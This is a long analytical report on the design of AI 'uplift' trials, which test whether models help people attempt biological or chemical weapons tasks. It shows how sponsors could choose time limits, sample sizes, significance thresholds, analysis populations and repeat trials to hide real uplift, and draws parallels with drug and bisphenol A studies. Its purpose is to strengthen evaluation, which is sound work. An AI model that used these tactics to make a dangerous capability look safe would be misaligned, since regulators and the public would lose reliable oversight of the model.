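| Task | Time limit | Control group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mainly saves time | 2 days | 0% | 0% | 0 points | None |
| AI mainly saves time | 10 days | 15% | 45% | 30 points | 3.0 |
| AI mainly saves time | 40 days | 60% | 66% | 6 points | 1.1 |
| People must learn to use the AI | 2 days | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 1.0 |
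| People must learn to use the AI | 10 days | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 1.2 |
| People must learn to use the AI | 40 days | 30% | 66% | 36 points | 2.2 |

A rule that applies when AI doubles the success rate would take effect only with a 10-day limit for the first task and only with a 40-day limit for the second, so a longer limit isn't always more cautious. A sponsor that recorded finishing times in a pilot would know which limit hides the uplift, and it could defend any of them, for example by arguing that two days suits an attacker in a hurry or that 40 days suits a patient one.

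Researchers who want to detect uplift also choose time limits with the result in mind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests limiting participants' time as one way to create an obstacle that is hard to overcome without AI.

People can reasonably disagree about whether saved time should count as uplift. If attackers have months to spare, an AI that only makes them faster doesn't create new attackers. But a faster attacker gives the police less time to notice, spends less money and can try again sooner. A rule based only on the final success rate doesn't measure these effects.

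### Six days sooner at Active Site

In Active Site's trial, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the control group (P = 0.02). The AI group's final success rate was also higher, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.059). The two results overlap, so they may not show that AI made people faster without making them more likely to succeed.

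The six-day difference is between averages of 33.3 days for the AI group and 39.3 for the control group. Participants who stayed to the end without succeeding count as having taken the full 53 days, so a group with more successes gets a lower average even if its successful members were no faster. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that more than half of the six days came from the AI group's extra successes. Successful AI users probably finished only three or four days sooner than successful control participants.

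The test of final success counts dropouts as failures, whereas the time analysis uses their data only up to when they left. Among regular attenders, final success also differed significantly. Cell culture was the only one of six time comparisons of this kind to reach significance. If AI had no effect on any of the six and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four.

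Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat the completion times as a sign of overall efficiency, not of speed on a particular task.

The median times give some idea of what an earlier cut-off would have shown. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. The confidence interval around the control group's median starts at day 35, which implies that roughly 40% of that group or fewer had succeeded by day 31. If the trial had ended then, three weeks early, the gap would have been at least about 10 percentage points and the ratio at least about 1.25, which is close to the final result or larger. With groups of this size, a gap has to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

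Ending the trial much earlier would have produced a floor effect. Participants had to keep their cells growing through three rounds, so nobody could have succeeded at cell culture within a few days. Virus production opened about two weeks after cell culture, so nobody could have succeeded in the core sequence in a two-week trial, however good the AI was.

In the warm-up task, the control group caught up. Half of the AI group had passed by about day two, and half of the control group by about day three. By the end of the trial, the two groups' success rates differed by only 4 percentage points, a ratio of 1.05.

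Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer, because few people finished the harder tasks. It is hard to predict which group would gain more from the extra time. The AI group was further along at nearly every step and might have turned that lead into completed tasks, but the control group might also have caught up, as it did in the warm-up.

### A gap that widened at Scale AI

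In the Scale AI study, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence every 30 minutes. Zhang found that the AI group's scores rose over time on most sets of tasks, while the control group's stayed largely flat. The gap therefore usually widened, and a shorter time limit would probably have shown less uplift. It would still have shown some, at least on the three sets where participants had to select every correct statement, because the AI group's answers on those sets needed fewer corrections at every checkpoint.

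The long virology design task was the main exception. The AI group's performance declined slightly over time, and the control group had the higher average running total throughout, so no earlier cut-off would have put the AI group ahead.

Active Site's control group kept improving for weeks, while the scores of Scale AI's control group stayed flat. Feedback is a plausible explanation. Someone in a laboratory can see that their cells have died and try something else, but people answering written questions get no sign that an answer is wrong. Extra time helps people much less when they can't learn from their mistakes. Scale AI's participants could also stop when they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, so the flat scores may partly reflect people giving up.

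A time limit can also make a time saving look smaller than it is. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 published papers by rerunning their code. Those who worked with an AI agent took about half as long as those without. One-fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit unfinished, while every session with AI finished in time, so Nadgir and colleagues think the true saving was probably larger.

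Suppose eight of ten control sessions take two hours each and the other two would take six. The true average is 2.8 hours, but a three-hour limit cuts the recorded average to 2.2. If the AI group averages one hour, the measured speed-up falls from 2.8 times to 2.2 times.

The effect looks even smaller if a sponsor counts completed sessions instead of hours. In the experiment, participants finished about 80% of sessions without AI and 100% with it, a ratio of 1.25. A developer could accurately report either that its AI halved the time or that it raised completion by a quarter, but only the first result would trigger a rule based on doubling.

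### Limits on stages, attempts and study

Scale AI allowed 13 hours for the long virology task but divided them into separate limits. Participants had two hours to learn the material, up to one hour for the first part and up to two hours for each of the other five parts. An AI user who finished one part early could not spend the saved time on a harder one.

This matters most when AI helps with only some stages. For example, a task might have four stages that take 2, 2, 2 and 5 hours without AI. The AI cuts each of the first three to one hour and doesn't help with the last. With a total limit of eight hours, the AI user finishes on time, while the control participant, who needs 11 hours, fails. If the sponsor splits the eight hours into two per stage, both fail at the last stage and the trial finds no uplift.

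Rules about when a stage opens have similar effects. Active Site let everyone move on from the warm-up by day 10, so a slow start excluded no one, but people who passed early still started the next stage sooner. The RNA measurement task opened in session 23 of 39 for logistical reasons, leaving 17 sessions to complete it. Participants in the AI group had GPT-5 for 12 of those 17, so this task's result depends more on a newer model than the cell culture result does.

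Active Site allowed unlimited attempts. For cell culture, successful participants needed a median of three attempts in the AI group and four in the control group. In the warm-up, the medians were five and eight, and in the other three tasks they were two in both groups. A limit of three attempts at cell culture would have let at least half of the successful AI users pass, but no more than half of the successful control participants. This assumes people would have worked the same way under a limit, but they might have prepared more carefully.

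Unlimited attempts let participants replace good advice with trial and error, which tends to help the control group catch up. How realistic this is depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for an attacker. Active Site supplied the materials for free, while a real attacker would have to buy more after each failure and risk attracting attention.

The speed of feedback also limits how many attempts fit into a trial. In DNA assembly, participants could send several samples a day for analysis and got results within 24 hours. If results took a week, a participant might manage only a few attempts. A sponsor could cause such a delay just by choosing a cheaper laboratory service.

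Reports usually give a trial's length in days or weeks, so study between sessions is easy to overlook. Active Site's eight-week trial had 156 hours of sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, and banned research outside them. Without the ban, the control group could have studied textbooks and videos in the evenings, which might have narrowed the gap between the groups. The AI group could have studied then too, so the net effect is uncertain. The ban also made secret AI use less likely, which is a good reason to have one.

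At Scale AI, participants ran their own timers and paused them for breaks. The time limits therefore depended on their honesty, and they could keep thinking about a problem while the timer was paused.

### The price of a longer trial

Longer trials are usually more realistic, since few serious attacks can be carried out in an afternoon, and they give participants time to get better at using the AI. But practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that longer, more realistic studies are more prone to leakage, and that short, tightly controlled ones protect the comparison but may not reflect real use.

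Problems accumulate over a longer trial. If 2% of the control participants who were still following the rules began using AI each week, about 15% would have done so after eight weeks. More participants also drop out of a longer trial, and the developer has more chances to change the model partway through.

A badly supervised long trial can give a null result as easily as a very short one if there is enough leakage. A sponsor that wants a null result could choose a short trial and cite leakage as the reason, or choose a long one for realism and save money on supervision. Either decision would look reasonable. Short trials are sound when the real activity is short, or when a pilot shows that most people who eventually succeed do so quickly.

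Readers often can't judge the time limit because reports leave it out. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' published reports make it hard to know what an uplift study involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

### Reporting results over time

A sponsor has less room to choose a convenient cut-off if it must report how many people in each group had succeeded by each day. In the first invented task, a report on day 40 that gave only the final rates would show a ratio of 1.1. A report that included the daily figures would also show that AI had tripled the success rate by day 10. *Measuring skill-based uplift* recommends a related approach, which is to take several measurements at key points in the work instead of recording a single pass or fail after a set time.

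Recording results over time takes little effort. Active Site logged when participants completed each task, and Scale AI only had to collect a form every half hour. Frequent checkpoints may interrupt people or prompt them to rethink their answers, but this affects both groups.

A sponsor that publishes full curves can still choose how to summarise them. In Active Site's warm-up task, the AI group's advantage was significant in one standard test of completion times (P = 0.016) but not in a comparison of average times (P = 0.36). Part of the difference arises because the first test could detect only an advantage for the AI group. The two methods also weight early and late successes differently. A sponsor would therefore have to specify the summary in advance, as it would a cut-off.

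Full curves also cannot show what would have happened after the trial ended. A two-day trial of the first invented task would produce two flat lines at zero, and reporting them hour by hour would add nothing. Even eight weeks may be too short. Active Site's control group reached a 50% success rate in cell culture only eight days before the end, and people in it were still succeeding after that.

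## Sample size and the rule for reading the result

Even with a well-chosen task and plenty of time, a trial can miss uplift by chance. Suppose an AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, and a sponsor tests it with 20 people in each group. On average, two people succeed without the AI and four succeed with it. A few lucky or unlucky participants can close that gap, so in about a quarter of such trials the AI group does no better than the control group. In most of the rest, the AI group's lead is too small to be statistically significant.

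Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. If an AI doubles the success rate and a trial has 80% power to detect a doubling, the trial still has a one in five chance of finding no significant uplift. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90% power. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It falls when few participants succeed and when the decision rule requires stronger evidence to call a difference significant.

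### How many people a trial needs

Active Site planned for 90% power. About 75 people per group would have been enough if success rates on the core sequence had been the 18.8% and 40.4% that Hong and colleagues expected. The team calculates that at the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means a rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, slightly less than a doubling.

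A standard approximation gives the number of people that each group needs:

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate in the control group and q is the rate in the AI group. The value of a depends on the significance threshold and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which tests only for an improvement, while b is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 250 people per group. Active Site's final analysis used an exact test, which is more conservative when successes are rare and would need about 280 per group.

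The required sample size depends heavily on how many people succeed without the AI. If 20% do, about 62 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate, but if only 2% do, each group would need about 900. A research team has to guess this rate before the trial, and a small pilot won't help much. Even in Active Site's full trial, the 6.6% rate represents only five people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

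A sponsor that wants a null result is more likely to get one from a small trial, which also costs less. If an AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with 250 people per group gives a null result about 20% of the time, and one with 50 per group does so about 70% of the time.

### What the small early studies could show

In a 2024 study by RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes RAND as concluding that language models did not increase access to information at the time. Fifteen teams are too few to support a claim that strong, because even if the teams were all comparable and split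 almost evenly, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average AI team's plan was better than about nine in ten of the internet-only teams' plans.

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was smaller still. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. Three AI users and one control participant finished on the first attempt. After everyone who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three AI users and two control participants. The uplift ratio is therefore 3, 1.3 or 1.5, depending on which result is used. None of these ratios is close to statistically significant, because with five people per group, the groups must differ by at least four people to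 reach significance on a one-sided exact test.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports the pilot, calls the results "consistent with" uplift and says that a larger study would have to measure how much there is. It also argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. It recommends that researchers instead record in detail how AI changes what people do and where they go wrong, and says that regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer from such studies.

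When a trial decides whether a developer must add safeguards, its result has to be read as a yes or a no. The trial therefore needs a decision rule, because a detailed description alone would let the sponsor choose the reading it prefers. Such a description is still a good way for researchers to learn how AI helps people.

The pilot's paper also suggests a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group, based on how persistent an attacker would be. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after each failure, the group should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. Linking group size to persistence is useful, but 100 people are too few. With a group of that size, there is only a 63% chance of observing even one such success, and reaching 95% would take about 300 people. The rule also doesn't cover how many control participants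 are needed to show that the AI caused the success.

### Corrections for many comparisons

OpenAI's study had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet, making four groups of 25. Everyone answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, and expert graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 users scored higher on accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. They also scored higher on completeness, by 0.82 points among the biologists and 0.41 among the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

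This correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI measured five things (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) on five tasks in two sets of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If a model had no effect and the comparisons were independent, testing each at 5% would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Dividing 5% by 50 lowers the threshold to 0.1% and keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

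The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. A comparison that has 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has only about 27% at 0.001. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had no need to correct for other comparisons. It doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both. So the headline finding that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive, depended partly on how many other things OpenAI had measured.

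There is a good case against this correction. Accuracy scores on five related tasks mostly measure the same thing, so a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. It also gives every outcome equal weight, so a sponsor that wants a null result could add unimportant outcomes to make it harder for the important ones to reach significance. But choosing total accuracy as the main outcome after seeing that it would be significant is the kind of selection that corrections are meant to prevent. Naming one main outcome in advance would have avoided both problems.

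OpenAI had no obvious motive to hide the effect. It published the footnote and interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. It also gave a reason other than cost for the small number of participants. Everyone who takes part in such a study learns more about making biological weapons, so OpenAI wanted to expose as few people as possible. That concern is legitimate, but a study this small can detect only very large effects, as OpenAI points out.

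Other teams have made the opposite choice. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tasks in their laboratory trial, because each task tests a different skill. Both choices are defensible, so a sponsor that is free to choose can pick whichever is more likely to give the result it wants.

### Which mistake is worse

The usual 5% threshold comes from fields where researchers most want to avoid false claims of success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would require P below 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. If a trial has 80% power with a two-sided test at 0.05, the stricter threshold cuts its power to about 50%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 70% more participants.

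This protects the public from exaggerated claims that an AI product makes workers more productive, but in a safety trial it protects the developer. The table shows the effect of different thresholds in a trial the size of Active Site's, with about 76 people per group and a control success rate of 6.6%. The figures use the same approximation as before.

| Threshold (one-sided) | False alarm if the AI has no effect | Detection if the AI doubles success |
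|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 39% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 11% |

The guidelines ask researchers to report exact P values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, and to describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant. They don't recommend treating a P value above 0.005 as proof that there is no uplift. But a decision rule needs a dividing line, and a sponsor could cite 0.005 as the strictest scientific standard available.

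OpenAI makes the opposite argument. It calls its study a possible "tripwire", and writes that when a test is meant to warn of danger, missing a real risk may be far worse than a false alarm. This would justify a looser threshold than 5%. How much looser depends on what follows a positive result. A 20% chance of a false alarm is easy to accept if a positive result only leads to a second, larger trial, but harder to accept if it blocks a release for months, because one in five harmless models would be held back.

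### Rules that require several tests to succeed

The Amazon study combined several of these features in one decision rule. For each stage of a plan, technical experts rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Security experts estimated how likely the attacker was to be caught and how likely they were to carry out the non-scientific work. Both groups also rated the whole plan. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one of these scores met all of the following conditions.

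- The gain was statistically significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction.
- It was at least 10% of the range of the scale.
- Both of these were true for plans made from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it.

A single score is enough to exceed the threshold, and each plan had more than 20 scores, so a model that helped with only one stage could still exceed it. This makes uplift easier to find, but the Bonferroni correction offsets much of that advantage. The 10% condition is sensible because a very large trial can find differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

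The last condition is the hardest to justify. Gupta and colleagues require both comparisons to show uplift so that noise in one of them can't trigger the rule. But if each comparison has an 80% chance of finding real uplift, and the two are independent, both find it only 64% of the time. Participants who have already made a plan may also leave the model less to improve. An attacker needs only one of the two kinds of uplift, and Gupta and colleagues write that these "capture fundamentally different phenomena" and that in at least one domain they moved significantly in opposite directions.

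The chemical domain shows the effect of this condition. The model improved the operational side of revised chemical plans by nearly the threshold amount, but there was no matching technical uplift, so the study recorded no material uplift. The paper doesn't explain how the radiological domain met the condition for revised plans, since it mentions significant gains there only in plans made from scratch. If the team applied the condition loosely in that domain, it did so against the sponsor's interest.

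An overall finding of uplift required three more criteria to be met at once. The model had to give expert-level instruction in at least 10% of sampled cases and practical technical instruction in more than 70% of plans, and it did both in every domain. For the third criterion, reliability, experts estimated how likely each plan made with the model was to succeed, and the study compared their average estimates with the record of real plots.

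| Domain | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% |

The thresholds are the shares of known plots in which the attackers used a weapon, so the rule is most lenient in the domain where past attackers most often used one. The rule also does not take the control group into account. A model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 11% in the chemical domain would still be far below the threshold.

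Each estimate in the table is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the security experts. For the chance that a biological attack would cause mass casualties, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the security experts' was 19.6%. The threshold was 4%, so the study recorded a result below it, although the mean of the two averages was about 11%. Using the lower average did not change the verdicts on the chemical and biological domains, because both had already failed the test for material uplift. But another developer could adopt the same rule and pass on the reliability criterion alone.

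Requiring a result to exceed several criteria before it counts as a sign of danger is reasonable when each criterion rules out a different kind of false alarm. But it also means that the sponsor passes if the result falls short on any one of them. A rule designed to catch danger could instead require the developer to investigate whenever any important criterion is exceeded, though this would produce more false alarms.

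### Who counts in the analysis

Researchers have to decide how to count participants who leave a trial early. Active Site's main analysis included everyone and counted those who left as failures. This intention-to-treat analysis preserves the fair comparison that random assignment creates. The supporting analysis included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early.

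For cell culture, the choice determines whether the result is significant at 5%. So does the choice between Fisher's exact test and the z-test it replaced, a standard comparison of two percentages. The z-test would have worked for cell culture because there were plenty of successes. The z-test values in this table come from applying the test to the published counts.

| People counted | Fisher's exact test | z-test |
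|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a group | P = 0.059 | P = 0.042 |
| Regular attenders only | P = 0.025 | P = 0.016 |

Hong and colleagues found significant uplift in three of their four analyses, but not in the one they had committed to before they knew who had used the AI. That commitment is the reason to believe they didn't choose the analysis for its result. If they had also corrected for testing four tasks separately, the significance threshold would have been 0.0125, and none of the four analyses would have met it. They also used one-sided tests, which make uplift easier to find. Two-sided tests would have roughly doubled each P value.

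Counting everyone in the AI group, including people who never use the AI, dilutes its measured effect and helps a sponsor that wants a null result. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the AI and 20% succeed if they use it, but 30% of the AI group never open it. The group's success rate is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%, so a rule that requires the success rate to double doesn't take effect. In the OpenAI study, using the model was optional, and a small but notable share of people with access never used it. OpenAI points out that this could make the model look weaker than it is, although real attackers might also underrate AI.

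Leaving out the people who ignored the AI would not solve this, because they may differ from the rest. If the most capable participants saw no need for help, removing them would weaken the AI group while the control group kept its most capable members. A better approach would be to make sure during the trial that people use the AI, and to report the result both for everyone and for those who took part fully. If the two results differ, the sponsor shouldn't decide which one counts.

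### Running the trial again

A sponsor that dislikes its first result can order another trial. If an AI doubles the success rate and each trial has 80% power to detect this, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three trials gives a null result (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the sponsor can publish that one. With trials the size of Active Site's, the first would give a null result about 61% of the time, and at least one of the first two would about 85% of the time.

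When combined, however, the same three trials, each with 80% power, have more than 99% power, so an analysis that included all of them would almost certainly find the uplift. This works only if outsiders know that all three took place. Registering each trial before it starts and requiring a result from each would make any missing result visible.

Repetition can also be unfair to developers. If an AI has no effect and a regulator orders three trials, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 14% chance that at least one will show uplift. Under a rule that treats any single positive result as decisive, more testing would make a harmless model more likely to be penalised. Pooling the results is fair to both sides, provided the trials are similar enough to combine and the decision to pool them is made before the results are known.

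### Making the sponsor show that uplift is small

All of these problems arise because the sponsor passes unless the trial proves uplift. A regulator could instead require the sponsor to show that uplift is below a stated limit, such as a doubling. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval would then have to fall below that limit. Drug researchers use the same logic when they test whether a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

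Active Site's main result gives different verdicts under the two approaches. Its success ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result passes a rule that asks for no significant uplift, because the interval includes 1, but fails one that asks the sponsor to rule out a doubling, because the interval also includes 2. (Active Site wasn't trying to satisfy either rule.)

Ruling out a doubling takes more people than detecting one. If the AI has no effect, so that both groups succeed at the same rate p, the number needed in each group is approximately:

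n = (a + b)² × 2 × [(1 − p) / p] / (ln L)²

L is the limit on the ratio, and ln is the natural logarithm, which statisticians use because ratios behave more regularly on that scale. With p at 6.6% and L at 2, the formula gives 6.18 × 28.3 / 0.480, or about 365 people per group. The change of scale explains part of the increase from the earlier figure of 250. On the logarithmic scale, detecting a doubling takes about 267 people per group, so ruling one out takes roughly 100 more people per group.

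This table compares the two rules at several trial sizes, again with 6.6% of the control group succeeding. The figures for the smallest trials are rough.

| People per group | Chance of passing "no significant uplift" if the AI doubles success | Chance of passing "doubling ruled out" if the AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 23% |
| 100 | 53% | 37% |
| 250 | 20% | 66% |
| 365 | 9% | 80% |
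| 500 | 3% | 90% |

A small trial makes a dangerous model more likely to pass under the first rule. Under the second rule, it mostly hurts the sponsor of a harmless model, giving that sponsor a selfish reason to recruit enough people. A model that truly doubles the success rate passes the second rule only about 5% of the time, whatever the size of the trial. But a sponsor that ran three trials of such a model would have about a 14% chance of at least one undeserved pass, so this rule also needs a limit on repeats.

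A trial with two groups of 365 would need 730 people, almost five times as many as Active Site recruited. If costs rose in proportion from METR's estimate of $1.9 million, the trial would cost about $9 million and take more than 100,000 hours of participants' time. Fixed costs such as planning wouldn't grow as fast, but laboratory space and staff might be hard to find whatever the budget. A large developer could probably afford this for an important model, but a small company or a university probably couldn't.

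Even then, a developer whose model gives no help would fail one time in five. If the model helps a little, the trial has to be far larger, because the true value is closer to the limit. If the real ratio were 1.42, Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task, ruling out a doubling would take about 1,260 people per group. Such a rule puts the burden of uncertainty on developers, who could fairly object that they didn't create it. But someone has to bear it, and under the usual rule it falls on the people whom a missed danger would harm.

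The sponsor would also have a new reason to prefer an easier task, since more successes make the estimate more precise. If 20% of the control group succeeded, about 103 people per group would be enough to rule out a doubling. An easier task is mostly a good thing, because it moves the trial away from the floor, where almost no one succeeds. But if more than half of the control group succeeds, as in Active Site's cell culture task, a doubling is impossible and the sponsor passes with almost no effort.

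The choice of limit would attract lobbying too. With a limit of 3 instead of 2, about 145 people per group would be enough at Active Site's base rate. Active Site's main result would also have passed, since its interval ends at 2.62. It would have passed with a limit of 10 percentage points on the difference as well, because that interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. At a base rate of 6.6%, a 10-point limit allows an AI to multiply the success rate by up to two and a half.

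A larger trial only makes the result more precise. If participants barely know how to use the AI, or the control group secretly uses it too, a trial with thousands of people will measure very precisely how little uplift those people got. A sponsor that has to prove low uplift therefore has good reason to recruit many participants but little reason to train them. A positive control, such as an AI already known to help with the task, would guard against this.

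Some trials can never be large enough for such a rule. Anthropic's chemical trial for Mythos 5 had only ten chemists, and there may not be hundreds of suitable specialists willing to take part. For thresholds about uplift to experts, a regulator would have to rely more on other evidence, such as expert review of the model's answers.

A decision rule can include an inconclusive outcome as well as pass and fail. If the whole interval is above 1, the trial has found uplift, and if the whole interval is below the limit, the sponsor has shown that any uplift is small. (A very large trial could do both.) If the interval includes both 1 and the limit, as Active Site's does, the trial hasn't settled the question. What the developer must do after an inconclusive result is a policy choice rather than a statistical one. If the developer may release the model without safeguards, it still benefits from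 running a small trial. If the safeguards must stay on until better evidence arrives, it has a reason to pay for a larger one.

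## How sponsors have shaped trials and safety tests in other industries

Uplift trials are too new for anyone to know how often sponsors use the freedom the design gives them. Medicine and chemical safety have a much longer record. Researchers in those fields have compared thousands of studies by who paid for them, and some remedies for sponsor influence have been in use long enough to judge whether they work.

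### Drug trials in which the sponsor's product wins

A 2012 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, covered 48 comparisons of industry-funded trials with others. Industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if half of independent trials favoured the treatment, about two-thirds of industry-funded ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms. A 2017 update drew on 75 comparisons covering more than 8,000 trials and got much the same results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

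The 2012 review found no difference between the two groups in risk of bias, a standard rating that covers flaws such as faulty random assignment, so the companies were not simply running sloppier trials. Part of the explanation was that some authors drew conclusions their data didn't justify. The choice of comparison may be another part. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A more innocent explanation is that companies usually have good reason to think a drug works before they pay for a large trial. The 1.32 figure combines all of these effects, so it doesn't measure how much sponsors distort results.

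Trials that compare rival drugs reveal a sponsor's influence more clearly, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, and two doctors who didn't know who had paid for each trial judged which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug did so in 27 of the 30 (90%), when about half would be expected if sponsorship made no difference. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid.

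Two of the researchers then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsor, and looked for choices that could have tilted the result.

| Choice | What some trials did | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's maximum dose | Allowed up to 12 mg a day of risperidone, when evidence pointed to 4–8 mg | More side effects without more benefit |
| Rival's maximum dose | Capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg | A weaker rival |
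| Speed of dose increases | Raised one drug's dose slowly in a short trial | Less time for that drug to work |
| Patients admitted | Did not say whether they excluded people whom the older drug had already failed to help | An older drug that may start at a disadvantage |
| Margin for "no worse than" | Accepted little more than 60% of the rival's effect | A clearly weaker drug can pass as equivalent |

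Dose is the most useful of these for thinking about uplift trials. The manufacturer of risperidone used 2–6 mg a day in its trials, while competitors testing against risperidone consistently used higher doses of it. In an uplift trial, the "dose" is how much help people get from the AI, which depends on their training, their time and the version they use. A sponsor under pressure to meet a safety requirement gains by underdosing its own product, and no competitor has a commercial reason to complain.

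Heres and colleagues call most of the biases subtle, see no sign of a deliberate attempt to mislead, and say there is no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Proof would require repeating a trial without the suspect choice. The company trials were often better run than the independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. The doctors rated abstracts, so part of the 90% may come from favourable wording.

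Some sponsors were probably right, too. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. In that analysis, olanzapine was more effective than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone was more effective than quetiapine. These results support the first two claims in the title of the 2006 review and contradict the third.

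Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competing drug's manufacturer to propose its dose, because the manufacturer knows the drug best and would lose from a bad choice. Independent experts could also set the dose, or a regulator could check the plan before the trial starts. The review has no evidence on how well these proposals work.

### Safety tests in which the sponsor wants to find nothing

Companies whose products may be harmful are a closer parallel to an AI developer under compliance pressure, because they too want their tests to find no harm.

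Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the intervention studies, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable finding, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding. If funding made no difference, the probability that all seven unfavourable findings would fall in the second group is less than 1 in 100.

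The dispute over bisphenol A is longer and more instructive. Manufacturers use this chemical, which acts like the hormone oestrogen, in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and people swallow tiny amounts of it. In the 1990s, biologist Frederick vom Saal's laboratory reported that feeding pregnant mice similarly low doses enlarged the prostates of their male offspring. Other laboratories then looked for many kinds of low-dose effects.

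In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 animal studies published by December 2004, of which 94 reported significant effects. More than 90% of the government-funded studies found effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures*, put the number of industry-funded studies at 11.

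Luck cannot explain a gap that wide, but the count doesn't show which side was wrong. Vom Saal was defending his own discovery. Academic researchers also have an incentive to find effects, because a small study that finds nothing is harder to publish. The two sides also often measured different things, with the academics looking at subtle changes in tissue and behaviour and the industry-funded laboratories mostly at organ weights, fertility and visible disease.

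### The insensitive rat and the missing positive control

One large industry-funded study, led by the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, followed three generations of rats and found no effects at low doses. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, object that the strain of rat barely responds to oestrogen. They say that these rats show the kinds of effects the study looked for only when given at least 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day of the oestrogen in contraceptive pills. Women on the pill take less than a hundredth of that dose. If an animal hardly reacts to a powerful oestrogen, its failure to react to a much weaker one is poor evidence of safety. An uplift trial would have a similar flaw if its participants could barely use a chatbot.

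A positive control can expose this problem. In these experiments, it was a group of animals given a known oestrogen. Vom Saal and Welshons write that it is meant to show that the test system responds to this class of chemical and that the laboratory is competent to detect a response. They argue that without one, nobody can interpret a finding of no effect.

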